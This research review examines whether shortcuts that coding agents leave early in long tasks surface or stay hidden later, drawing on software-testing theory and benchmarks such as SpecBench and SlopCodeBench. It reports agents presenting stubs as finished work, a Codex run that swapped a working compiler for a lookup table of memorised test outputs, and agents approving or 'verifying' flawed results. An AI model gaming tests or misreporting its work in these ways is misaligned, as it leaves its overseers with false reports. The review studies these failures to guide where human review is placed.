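# Whether Later Stages of Long Agent Tasks Expose or Silently Inherit Earlier Shortcuts

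## Long agent tasks, hidden shortcuts and review gates

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by reading files, running commands, looking at the results and choosing the next step. Coding agents now build whole applications this way, over several hours or longer. Such a build is too long for a person to check at every step, and an agent may leave a piece unfinished early on, report it as done and carry on. The work that follows then depends on that piece. Sometimes the gap is discovered later because something breaks or a test fails, and sometimes the finished product contains a part that never worked. Where people should spend their limited review time depends on how often each outcome occurs and under what conditions.

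### Stages and handoffs

Developers run long tasks through a harness, a program that splits the work into stages and passes material between them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in a 2026 engineering post. A planner agent expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator agent then wrote the code in sprints, each devoted to one feature. After every sprint, an evaluator agent clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games into a specification of 16 features spread over ten sprints.

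The agents communicated through files. Before each sprint, the generator wrote down what it would build and how to verify it, and it and the evaluator exchanged responses until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The code carried over from sprint to sprint under version control, and the evaluator sent bug reports back to the generator. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, in a long run the harness either summarizes the earlier conversation in place or starts a fresh agent with a written summary of the current state and the next steps.

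A handoff is any such transfer of text, code or results from one stage or agent to the next, and handoffs differ in how much information they carry. Code contains everything about what the agent built, but the next stage has to open the file. A test result may be only a pass or a fail, and a later stage may learn nothing about an earlier one beyond the word "done" in a progress file. A summary contains only what its writer put in, and agents are poor judges of their own work. Anthropic found that they tended to praise it confidently even when a human observer would have found it plainly mediocre.

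### Why people review only part of the work

The volume of handoffs makes it impractical for a person to read every one, and one company's records give an idea of the scale. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (sets of proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.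 Automated reviewers made up much of the difference, with their coverage rising from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise over the same period, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about hidden shortcuts, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone will undo the change that introduced it.

Reviewers' own accounts are consistent with the logs that He and colleagues analysed. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time, and 40% saw changes without evidence of adequate testing that often. Keeping up with the volume had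 become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Some of the complaints predate AI, though, and equal numbers of respondents said they saw poorly tested changes more often and less often than before. Developers who used AI tools for review did not report less trouble keeping up. These are self-reports from a single company, and only about one in ten of the people invited took part.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, starts from the premise that an agent writes more code than any developer can review. Oversight then depends on the automated test suite, which the agent is working to pass. If the suite cannot distinguish a working component from an imitation of one, the reviewer sees passing tests and has no reason to look further.

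### The invoicing example and the basic terms

Suppose a company asks an agent to build an invoicing service, in five stages, for customers who pay in different currencies. In stage 1 the agent sets up a database of customers and invoices. In stage 2 it is supposed to write a function that looks up the exchange rate between two currencies, but it writes one that always returns 1.0 and reports the stage complete. In stage 3 it uses this function to compute invoice totals, and in stage 4 it builds monthly revenue reports from those totals. In stage 5 it tests the whole service. Whether the test exposes the shortcut depends on the test data and on what the test compares.

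The exchange-rate function is a shortcut, meaning work that leaves out part of what the user asked for but that the agent presents as complete. Hard-coded answers and unverified claims also fit this definition. The agent's intent doesn't matter, because later stages face the same code whether the agent forgot to come back to the function or hoped nobody would look. Shortcuts can also be large. In the *SpecBench* experiments, Zhao and colleagues found a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

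The function is also a stub, placeholder code that returns a fixed or trivial answer where a real implementation belongs. Stubs are common in programming and harmless while everyone knows about them. Each *SpecBench* task begins with starter code made of stubs that the agent has to replace. A stub becomes a shortcut when the agent reports it as finished work. Testers use the word in a related sense. *XUnit patterns* (Batchelder, 2007) quotes the software writer Martin Fowler's definition of a stub as an object that provides canned answers during a test. The "Temporary Test Stub" in *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a table of testing terms, is closer to the meaning here because it stands in for code that nobody has written yet.

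A mock replaces a real component during a test and gives scripted replies. To test how a service emails invoices, a developer might swap the mail server for a mock that answers "sent" every time, so that customers receive no stray messages. Fowler uses the term more narrowly, for replacements that also check whether they receive the expected calls. A mock is a legitimate tool in either sense, but the test gives no information about the real mail server.

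Every test needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result is right. For an invoice with two items at 40 dollars each and a tax rate of 20%, the oracle could be the expected total of 96 dollars. It could also be much looser, such as a requirement that the total be positive.

An integration test runs two or more components together to find faults in the connections between them. For instance, it might save an invoice through the database code and read it back through the reporting code. The retro game maker had such a fault when Anthropic had a single agent build it without a planner or evaluator. The game characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the player's input because the link between the character definitions and the running game was broken. An end-to-end test runs the whole system from its input to its final output. For the invoicing service, it might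 enter an order and check the monthly report.

A gate is a point where someone or something checks the work before it can continue or ship. Intermediate gates come between stages, and the final gate comes at the end. Anthropic's evaluator applied a gate after every sprint. A sprint that fell below the hard threshold for any criterion went back to the generator with an explanation of what was wrong. In the invoicing service, a colleague's review of the exchange-rate function before stage 3 would be an intermediate gate. The stage 5 test and any review before release make up the final gate.

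### What can happen to an early shortcut

A shortcut surfaces when a later stage produces a sign of it that someone could act on, such as a failed test, an error message or an absurd figure in a report.

In the best case, someone finds the shortcut and repairs it. The agent might open the exchange-rate function during stage 4, notice the constant and write a proper lookup. Agents often correct themselves mid-run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, mostly built on models from 2025, on command-line tasks. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. That figure covers all kinds of errors, so it does not show how often agents repair shortcuts.

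A shortcut can also surface without anyone acting on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The sample includes only failures, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all agent runs. A language model also did the annotation, and no human checked its consistency. Anthropic also saw this behaviour at a review gate. In early trials, its evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

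In the command-line runs, visible signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one such sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Easier tasks or clearer error messages may explain some of that difference, but it suggests that a visible sign alone is not enough to ensure that an agent recovers.

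The remaining possibility is silent inheritance, in which later work depends on the shortcut and no check or agent reports it. One of the command-line runs came close to this. An agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty reply for success. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory, and no error appeared for 16 consecutive steps. The mistake was revealed at step 23, when the agent tried to record its changes and the version-control program reported that there was no repository. The annotators judged that the run had been beyond recovery since step 6. The original fault was an unchecked assumption, and the run would have contained no sign of trouble if the task had ended one command earlier.

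The same case shows why silent inheritance is hard to count. A shortcut that no check detects leaves no entry in the logs, so researchers can find it only by other means, such as reading the code closely or running tests that the agent never saw.

### The final-gate question

A team that cannot review everything has to choose which stages to review. If later stages reliably expose earlier shortcuts, the team can concentrate review at the final gate, where reviewers can start from whatever failed in integration and end-to-end testing. If later stages do not reliably expose them, the final reviewers may see only a finished product, a passing test suite and stage reports that are all marked "complete". The team then needs intermediate gates, at least after the stages on which most of the later work depends. Early review takes time on work that may still change, but late review may mean rebuilding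 everything that depends on the fault.

Anthropic faced this decision with its own harness. When a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, the company dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build because the new model could keep a long build coherent without them. It had not measured whether shortcuts surface by themselves. In a later run of about four hours, which produced a music-recording program, the evaluator still found serious gaps. For example, audio recording was "still stub-only", meaning the button switched on and off but no sound came in from the microphone. A stub like this is easy to find at the final gate because anyone who tries the feature sees that it does nothing. The shortcut in the exchange-rate function is harder to notice because the function returns a plausible number.

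A final review gate is enough only if the shortcut leaves a sign that lasts until the end and the reviewer acts on it. Several kinds of evidence bear on these two conditions. Software testing theory explains when a fault can reach the output. Controlled experiments, in which researchers plant an error or have agents combine and extend earlier work, can isolate what makes a shortcut surface or persist. Studies of code repositories count how often agents use mocks and stubs in real projects. Recorded runs let annotators trace when an error entered and whether anyone responded. Case reports from long builds describe single projects in detail but do not provide rates. Experiments and cost models on where to place review estimate how many of the existing shortcuts a gate catches and what it costs to catch them there.

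## Software testing theory: when a fault reaches the output

A program can contain a fault and still pass every test, even if the tests run the faulty code. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Voas divided the path from a fault to a wrong output into steps and proposed a way to estimate how often each step occurs. He was studying ordinary programming errors, but the same steps apply to a stub that an agent leaves in the code.

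### Four conditions for exposing a fault

In *PIE* (propagation, infection and execution), Voas (1992) estimated three probabilities for a section of a program: that the program executes it, that the section affects the program's data, and that the affected data changes the output. A program's state is the set of values it holds at a given moment. A fault infects the state by making one of those values wrong, and the infection propagates if it then makes the output wrong.

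Voas and Miller explain in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* that a wrong output requires all three steps in sequence. They call an infection "cancelled" if it disappears before it reaches any output. The program then gives the right answer, and the fault stays hidden.

Voas and Miller estimate each probability with a separate experiment. For execution, they run the program on random inputs of the kind it would receive in use and count how often it reaches a given line. For infection, they make a small change to that line and count how often the change alters the data. If it does so in 345 of 1,000 executions, the estimate is 0.345. For propagation, they stop the program just after the line, overwrite a variable with a random value, let the program continue and check whether the output changes. All three estimates depend on the inputs, so one set of tests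 may expose a fault that another set misses.

A wrong output is no use to a tester unless something checks it. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, therefore work with four conditions. A test has to reach the faulty code, the fault has to infect the state, the infection has to reach a point that the test can observe, and an assertion has to check it there. The fourth condition concerns the oracle. The chance that a single test exposes a fault is the product of four probabilities:

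P(exposed) = P(executed) × P(state infected, given executed) × P(propagated, given infected) × P(oracle checks it, given propagated)

Because the factors multiply, the product is near zero if any one factor is. Code coverage, the share of the code that a test suite runs, measures only the first factor. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) illustrates this with a small calculator. The test starts at 0, adds 6 and checks that the result is even. It runs every line, so coverage is 100%. But if the programmer forgets to write the body of the "add" function, the value stays at 0, which is also even, and the test still passes.

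### The exchange-rate stub as a worked example

Suppose the company with the invoicing service keeps its accounts in euros, and one dollar is worth 0.90 euros, whereas the stub always returns 1.0. Any test that computes an invoice total runs the stub, so the first condition always holds. (A test that replaces the exchange-rate function with a mock would fail even this condition, because the stub would never run.)

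An invoice in euros needs no conversion, so the stub's rate of 1.0 is correct and the test executes the stub without infecting the state. An invoice for 100 dollars does infect it, because the total becomes 100 euros when it should be 90. Suppose the service requires a manager's approval for totals above 50 euros. Both 100 and 90 are above 50, so the invoice goes to the manager either way, and a test of the approval step passes. In another test, the wrong total might appear on the finished invoice, but that test also passes if the oracle checks only that the service produced a document.

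In an illustrative case, every test runs the stub (1.0), one test in ten uses a foreign currency (0.10), the wrong total reaches the test's result in half of those cases (0.5), and the oracle checks the amount in 40% of the cases that remain (0.4). A single test then exposes the stub with probability 1.0 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2%. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. It would take 114 tests to reach 90%.

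Better test data would help most here. If every test used a dollar invoice, each test's chance of exposing the stub would rise to 20%, and 20 tests would expose it about 99% of the time. Checking the exact amount whenever it is available would raise the chance per test to only 5%, or about 64% over 20 tests. If no test uses a foreign currency, the chance is zero however many tests there are.

Real tests are not independent. Programmers often copy one test to make the next, so a suite may use the same sample customer and the same loose assertion throughout. Suppose all 20 tests share one customer, who has a 10% chance of paying in dollars. Either every test infects the state or none does, so the chance that the suite exposes the stub falls from 33% to about 10%. An agent that writes both the stub and the tests may also overlook the same thing in both.

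Many tests can run the same altered code and all miss the change. Vera-Pérez and colleagues studied 312 cases in which deleting the body of a Java method, or replacing it with a fixed return value, made no test fail. On average, 20 tests ran each altered method, and 483 tests ran one of them. If each of those 483 tests had an independent 2% chance of exposing the change, the chance that all of them would miss it would be below 1 in 10,000, so they probably missed it for the same reason. The researchers selected only undetected changes, so these figures do not describe methods altered this way in general.

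### Coincidental correctness and failed error propagation

A test can run faulty code and still get the right answer in two ways. The fault may do no harm on that input, as with the euro invoice, or it may make the program's state wrong, with the error disappearing before it reaches the output, as with the approval rule. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) calls both cases coincidental correctness and uses failed error propagation only for the second.

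In their example of failed error propagation, a function should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3, and the next line takes the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 5, the function returns 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output doesn't reveal the fault. For an input of 4, it returns 12 instead of 6, which leaves a remainder of 0 instead of 2, so the fault is visible.

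Other papers divide the cases differently. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) call a pass "weak" coincidental correctness if the test reached the fault without infecting the state, and "strong" if it infected the state and still passed. They note that many papers use "coincidental correctness" to mean only the strong form. The strong form is close to failed error propagation, but it also includes cases where the output is wrong in a part the assertion does not check. Under Jahangirova and colleagues' definition, the error in those cases has propagated and the oracle is deficient.

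The differences in wording make published rates hard to compare. Jahangirova and colleagues listed earlier studies with rates from 7.4% to 78%. Most of those studies used artificial faults, and several drew on the same small set of programs.

### Two studies of real Java bugs

Defects4J is a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects, together with their fixes. Researchers can run the faulty and fixed versions on the same input and see where they differ. Two teams used it to measure how often an infection disappears. Their headline figures seem to conflict because their studies were designed differently.

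Jahangirova and colleagues first tested single methods (the unit level). They had a test generator aim for 1,000 executions of each fault, then compared the values of variables at matching points in the faulty and fixed methods. They obtained 258,372 executions of 329 methods. In 54% of these executions, the fault had an effect visible outside the method, and in the other 46% they found no difference in the state. The rate of failed error propagation, in which a fault infects the state but has no visible effect outside the method, was therefore zero.

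The kinds of bugs studied explain part of this result. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed a return statement or added a new early exit, so an infection had no further code to pass through. Java programmers also tend to write short methods, and Jahangirova and colleagues suspect that in longer ones more errors would disappear before reaching the output. They did not compare values inside loops.

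The system-level experiment could use only one of the six projects, the Closure Compiler, because the other five are libraries. The Closure Compiler is a complete program that reads JavaScript files and writes smaller equivalents. Thousands of JavaScript files from popular projects ran the faulty code for only 22 of its 132 suitable bugs, so the most common obstacle was that the inputs never executed the fault. The 22 bugs gave 528 executions. The output was wrong in 424 of them (80%). In another 60 (11.4%), the state was wrong at some point but the output was right, so about one infection in eight disappeared before reaching the output.

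The 11.4% estimate is fragile because all 60 cases came from four bugs, and 41 of them came from just one. Each of the 22 bugs also produced a wrong output in at least one execution, so system testing with varied inputs and an exact comparison of the output would have exposed them all.

Abou Assi and colleagues ran the tests that come with Defects4J instead of generating new ones. Students wrote two checks for the bugs by hand, and two of the researchers validated them. One check recorded whether a test had reached the bug, and the other whether the program's state had become wrong, or "infected". Across all the projects, 930 tests failed, 35,466 passed although the state was infected, and 56,274 reached the bug and passed without infecting the state. Of the tests that infected the state, 2.6% failed. Most of the tests came from the Closure Compiler, and the share rises to about 12% when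 that project is excluded.

The tests in Defects4J aren't labeled "unit" or "system", so the team ranked them by how many methods each one ran. Tests ran an average of 9 methods in the Commons Lang library and 734 in the Closure Compiler. Both weak and strong kinds of passes occurred at every level, but the number per failed test was higher among tests that ran more methods. The researchers described the trend across projects as "not very strong".

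Both studies found more hidden infections when a test ran more of the program. They seem to disagree about low-level tests, where Abou Assi and colleagues found many strong cases and Jahangirova and colleagues found none. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured. The finding of none covers only the code between the fault and the boundary of the method containing it, while even a small developer-written test may run several methods. Jahangirova and colleagues also compared everything visible outside the method with the correct version, which is a nearly perfect oracle. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on whatever the developers had chosen to assert.

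A smaller experiment by Abou Assi and colleagues supports this reading. They examined 464 end-to-end tests of nine faulty versions of two other programs, JTidy and NanoXML. In all 464, the infection was still present when the faulty function returned and disappeared only later. That matches the zero in the other study, although nine versions are too few to be conclusive. The agreement about system tests also depends largely on one program, the Closure Compiler, which supplied all of the system-level evidence in one study and most of the tests in the other.

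The oracle may make a large difference too. In the study by Jahangirova and colleagues, exact comparison of the Closure Compiler's output exposed 88% of the infected executions. In the other study, only about 1% of the developers' tests that infected the compiler's state failed. The two teams used different inputs and detected infections in different ways, so the oracle can't be the only cause of the gap.

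### Why end-to-end tests can miss faults

An end-to-end test can reach faulty connections between components that no unit test would execute, which gives it an advantage in the first factor of the formula. It is weaker in the third factor because a wrong value has to pass through more code before anything checks it.

Some operations are more likely than others to hide an error. Voas and Miller compare how many different inputs an operation can take with how many different outputs it can give. If invoice totals run from 1 to 200 whole euros, the approval rule reduces 200 inputs to two answers, so many wrong totals lead to the same answer as the right one. In Defects4J, Abou Assi and colleagues found that infections in passing tests had generally travelled along longer paths than infections in failing tests, through more conditions, divisions and remainder operations. The pattern was strong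 in four projects and weak in the other two.

Experiments with deliberate stubs point in the same direction. Niedermayr and colleagues took 14 Java projects and removed the logic of one method at a time, substituting a constant where the method had to return a value. They called a method "pseudo-tested" if at least one test ran it but no test failed after the removal. The mean share of pseudo-tested methods was 11.4% in the six projects with unit tests and 35.5% in the eight with system tests, where individual projects ranged from 6% to 71%. The two groups contain different projects, so part of the gap may come from how carefully their developers wrote tests.

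In *Is the Stack Distance Between Test Case and Method Correlated*, Niedermayr and Wagner (2019) counted the calls between each method and the nearest test in 21 projects. Within a project, methods further from a test were also more likely to be pseudo-tested, and the correlation reached 0.58.

Some pseudo-tested methods are only minor gaps. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated the original experiment on more than 28,000 methods and found pseudo-tested ones in every project. After examining 101 of these closely, they concluded that developers would not consider most of them worth testing further.

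Their later study traced why each of the 312 undetected changes had escaped. In 37% of cases, the change never infected the program's state. In another 37%, the infection disappeared before it reached the test, and in 27% it reached the test but no assertion checked it. A team that fixes only its assertions would therefore leave most of the gaps open.

Faults can go unnoticed for ordinary reasons. Several test suites compared objects only with identical ones, so a comparison method that always returned "true" gave the right answer every time. In a library that reads command-line options, Vera-Pérez and colleagues replaced a check for long option names with a constant "false". Seven tests called it 32 times, and the answer should have been "true" only once. That time, a second check, for short names, returned "true" and the program carried on correctly. In another project, they disabled a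 method that fetches stored results. The program recomputed each result, so every answer was right even though the storage feature no longer worked.

The invoicing service could hide the exchange-rate error in a similar way. Suppose the monthly report rounds revenue to the nearest thousand euros, and the correct figure is 48,290. The error on one 100-dollar invoice raises it to 48,300, which the report still shows as 48,000. The error on a hundred such invoices would add 1,000 euros, and the report would show 49,000. Later stages can therefore add up small errors as well as hide them, but someone will notice the larger error only if they know what the report should show.

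A direct test of the exchange-rate function fails at once because it compares the returned dollar-to-euro rate with 0.90. Jahangirova and colleagues therefore recommend checking intermediate steps during system tests, even though testers usually treat the system as a closed box at that stage. Voas and Miller suggest that modules should return more of their internal data so that tests can check it, but they acknowledge that this conflicts with the common practice of hiding a module's inner workings from the rest of the program.

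### How far the results apply to agents' shortcuts

Defects4J contains only bugs that people made, noticed and fixed. It omits bugs that nobody noticed, so it may make faults look easier to expose than they are. It also contains no shortcuts that an agent adjusted to pass a test suite.

That adjustment changes what a passing test means. An agent usually runs the visible tests as it works. If a stub fails one of them, the agent can write the real function, or it can change the stub until the test passes. A stub that remains at the end has already passed those tests, so running them again at the final gate provides no new evidence about it. In terms of the formula, the agent has selected a fault for which the product is zero on every visible test.

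The pseudo-testing experiments are closer to this situation because they use stubs, but Niedermayr and colleagues inserted their constants mechanically. The 11% and 35% are the shares of methods that a crude stub could replace without any test failing. An agent can see which tests fail and try something else, so more of its shortcuts could pass the same suite.

On new inputs, however, a shortcut may be easier to expose than an ordinary bug. The lookup table that replaced a compiler in the *SpecBench* experiments would almost certainly give a wrong result for any program outside the table, and even a loose oracle would probably catch the error. The exchange-rate stub is harder to expose because doing so requires both a foreign-currency invoice and an oracle that checks the amount. Held-out tests that combine several features can supply such inputs, but they still need a suitable oracle.

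Rates from one kind of fault may not hold for another. Jahangirova and colleagues repeated their unit-level experiment with 1,125 artificial faults, made by automatically applying small changes to correct code. Infections were not visible outside the method in 3.7% of the executions, compared with none for the real bugs in the same projects. The theory is useful for deciding what to examine in an agent's shortcut, but the Java percentages do not predict how often a shortcut will stay hidden.

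Unverified claims fit the model less neatly, because a sentence in a progress file has no program state to infect. A later agent can still rely on such a claim, and the outcome depends on whether the agent sees contrary evidence first. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, presents agents with false information and includes a case only if some permitted sequence of actions would reveal valid evidence against that information before the agent first uses it. The agent may still not take those actions. Shortcuts in an ordinary build are not screened this way, so an agent may have no chance to see evidence against a false claim before building on it.

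## Experiments in which coding agents combine or extend earlier work

Programs that agents write from scratch give more direct evidence than the Java bugs. In some experiments, an agent builds a program against tests of its separate features, and the researchers then test the features together. In others, the agent repeatedly extends its own program to meet new requirements. Later work may expose an earlier shortcut, or the agent may build around it.

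### How SpecBench measures the gap

Zhao and colleagues built *SpecBench* to compare how agents' code performs when features are tested one at a time and when they are tested together. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests that it can use as it works, each of which checks a single feature. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features. The 30 tasks range in size from a reader for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, with one of about 110,000 lines. The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. Every reference solution passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible.

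The result for each program is a single number:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as "reward hacking", or raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, because the agent can already tell from the specification to expect combined use.

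An agent can pass simple tests and fail harder ones because it left something out, or because it tried to build the whole system and got parts of it wrong. The gap between its results on simple and harder tests looks the same in both cases. A gap of zero doesn't prove success either. On the task of building a C compiler, some runs had no gap because the compiler didn't work at all.

The experiments comprised about 2,000 runs with three coding agents. OpenAI's Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode used several versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. Several of these companies have since released newer models. At each step of a run, the agent took an existing version of the program and tried to make it pass more visible tests. A step could last up to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and most runs took two to four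 hours. That is little time for the largest tasks, so some of the gaps may reflect the time limit.

### Task size and further work

Visible scores were high and almost identical across models, while held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures used to decide which version to work on next. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Newer models may therefore have smaller gaps, but the trend is no reason to assume the gap has disappeared.

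The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The paper's abstract gives 28 points and omits that the figure describes the largest gaps.) The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. But code length is a poor predictor for any single run, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

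Larger tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests, or one for every 96 lines of the reference solution. Those over 25,000 lines had an average of 54, or one for every 840 lines. The benchmark therefore can't separate the effect of a long task from that of having few tests for its size. A team whose agents write code much faster than anyone writes tests would face both long tasks and sparse testing.

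Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every step and found no reliable decline, although the gap should shrink if further work exposed earlier shortcuts. The typical gap stayed above zero for all three agents, and for Codex and Claude Code it started small and rose in later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often grew. The researchers suggest that agents kept adding fixes for individual features without improving the structure those features share. The visible tests gave the agents no reason to revisit that structure, so they could build on it for the rest of the run.

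### A database with separate parts and a compiler that compiled nothing

One task was to build a database that supports SQL, the standard database query language. An agent wrote separate code for choosing columns (SELECT), combining tables (JOIN), grouping rows (GROUP BY) and filtering the groups (HAVING). Each part passed its own tests, and the program scored 100% on the visible tests but 35% on the held-out tests.

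In a typical failure, a query joined a table of employees to a table of departments, grouped the rows by a column from the joined table and then filtered the groups. The grouping code couldn't find that column because the parts of the program did not share information about joined tables. The visible tests had run the grouping code, but never on a joined table. The error propagated as soon as a test combined the features, and the query failed.

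An integration test at the final gate would therefore have caught the fault. Fixing it would have taken a lot of work, though, because all four parts needed a common way to keep track of tables and columns. Zhao and colleagues call this "feature isolation" and say it was the most common kind of failure they found when they inspected the programs. They do not consider this case deliberate.

The lookup-table compiler was a deliberate exploit. Codex filled the table by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and recording the output of each one. The resulting compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

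Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure ranked versions by visible score, so it selected the lookup table. A final reviewer who looked only at the visible tests would have made the same choice. Later work had replaced a partly working program with one that compiled nothing, and the only score available to the agent went up.

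Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Feature isolation and failures on unusual inputs accounted for much more of the gap, and feature isolation was more common in programs written by weaker models. A reviewer who looks only for signs of cheating would therefore miss most of the programs that failed when someone used their features together.

Of the 299 held-out tests for the C compiler, 61 checked whether it rejects invalid programs, which is not a test of combining features. The visible tests covered features such as arithmetic, pointers and loops but not this behaviour, so this omission accounts for some of the gap on this task. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic built outside the benchmark, also lost most of its points on these tests.

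### What happened when the agent could see combined tests

One possible remedy is to give the agent tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues tried this with two expanded sets of visible tests. One added some combinations, and the other added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. They did not change the held-out tests.

The effect of letting the agent see combined tests varied by task. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. (The 35 points are the starting gap in this experiment, not the held-out score of the program described above.) On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

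The researchers think the SQL agents could connect the features but had lacked a reason to, while the compiler's parts depended on each other so closely that a change to satisfy one test could break another. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement is roughly three tests. For the compiler, Zhao and colleagues report only the change in the gap, which would grow if the program did worse on the held-out tests or better on the visible ones.

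Even so, the SQL result shows that an early integration test can change what the agent builds, as well as find faults at the end. The compiler result shows that an agent may be unable to fix a problem even after it is exposed.

### Faster GPU code that did not speed up training

The same team had found a similar gap in an earlier study, included as an appendix to the *SpecBench* paper. The agent tried to speed up each of 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation, such as a normalization step, on a graphics processor. Its visible score was the speed of the kernel running alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model-training program and measured how fast the whole program ran. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

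In 73.8% of the optimizations, the isolated score improved but end-to-end training did not. An agent could raise the isolated score in ways that might damage the complete program, such as by switching off the gradient calculations that training needs or writing a kernel that works only for a narrow range of data sizes.

The figure also includes harmless cases, because Zhao and colleagues counted any kernel that ran faster on its own but did not speed up training. If an operation takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster. A small measurement error could hide that gain, and a genuine but unimportant improvement would then count as reward hacking.

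The share of tasks with a better isolated score exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues think that agents find an exploit and then build on it. The trend fits that account, but it would also appear if the agents made most of the real improvements early and spent the remaining steps tuning the isolated score. Following individual exploits from step to step would help to distinguish these explanations.

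They also had the agent review its own history for signs of reward hacking. Review after every improvement in the isolated score lowered the reward-hacking rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%. Review after a random 15% of steps gave a similar result, but review after 10% or 20% of steps did not help. On ten algorithm-design problems, where the final score came from a larger hidden set of cases, review after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Because its effects were so inconsistent, self-review is a weak substitute for running the end-to-end test.

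### SlopCodeBench: agents that extend their own programs

*SpecBench* keeps the specification fixed while the agent works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the requirements in stages, so agents have to work with the consequences of their earlier decisions. The current version has 36 problems, up from 20 in an earlier version, and 196 checkpoints in total, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation.

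One problem is to write a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it only has to search Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it or add special cases. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent can do either.

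The researchers hide all their tests from the agent and never tell it the results. Core tests cover behaviour that the requirements state or show directly. Other tests cover error handling and less obvious cases, and regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The strict measure counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes every test, while the "isolated" measure requires it to pass only the tests for the new requirements.

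None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7; Claude Sonnet 4.6; six models from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5; Composer 2; GLM 5.1; Kimi K2.5 and K2.6; and MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict measure and 28.1% under the isolated one. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate on core tests alone, 67.3%, according to the results table, but the paper's text attributes that score to Opus 4.5.

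The difference between the strict and isolated rates shows how often an agent added new features correctly to a program with a fault elsewhere. GPT-5.5's rates correspond to 29 and 55 checkpoints. At 26 (nearly half) of the 55 checkpoints where its program met all the new requirements, at least one older test failed. The totals do not show whether the agent inherited the fault from an earlier checkpoint and built around it, or broke something old while adding the new features.

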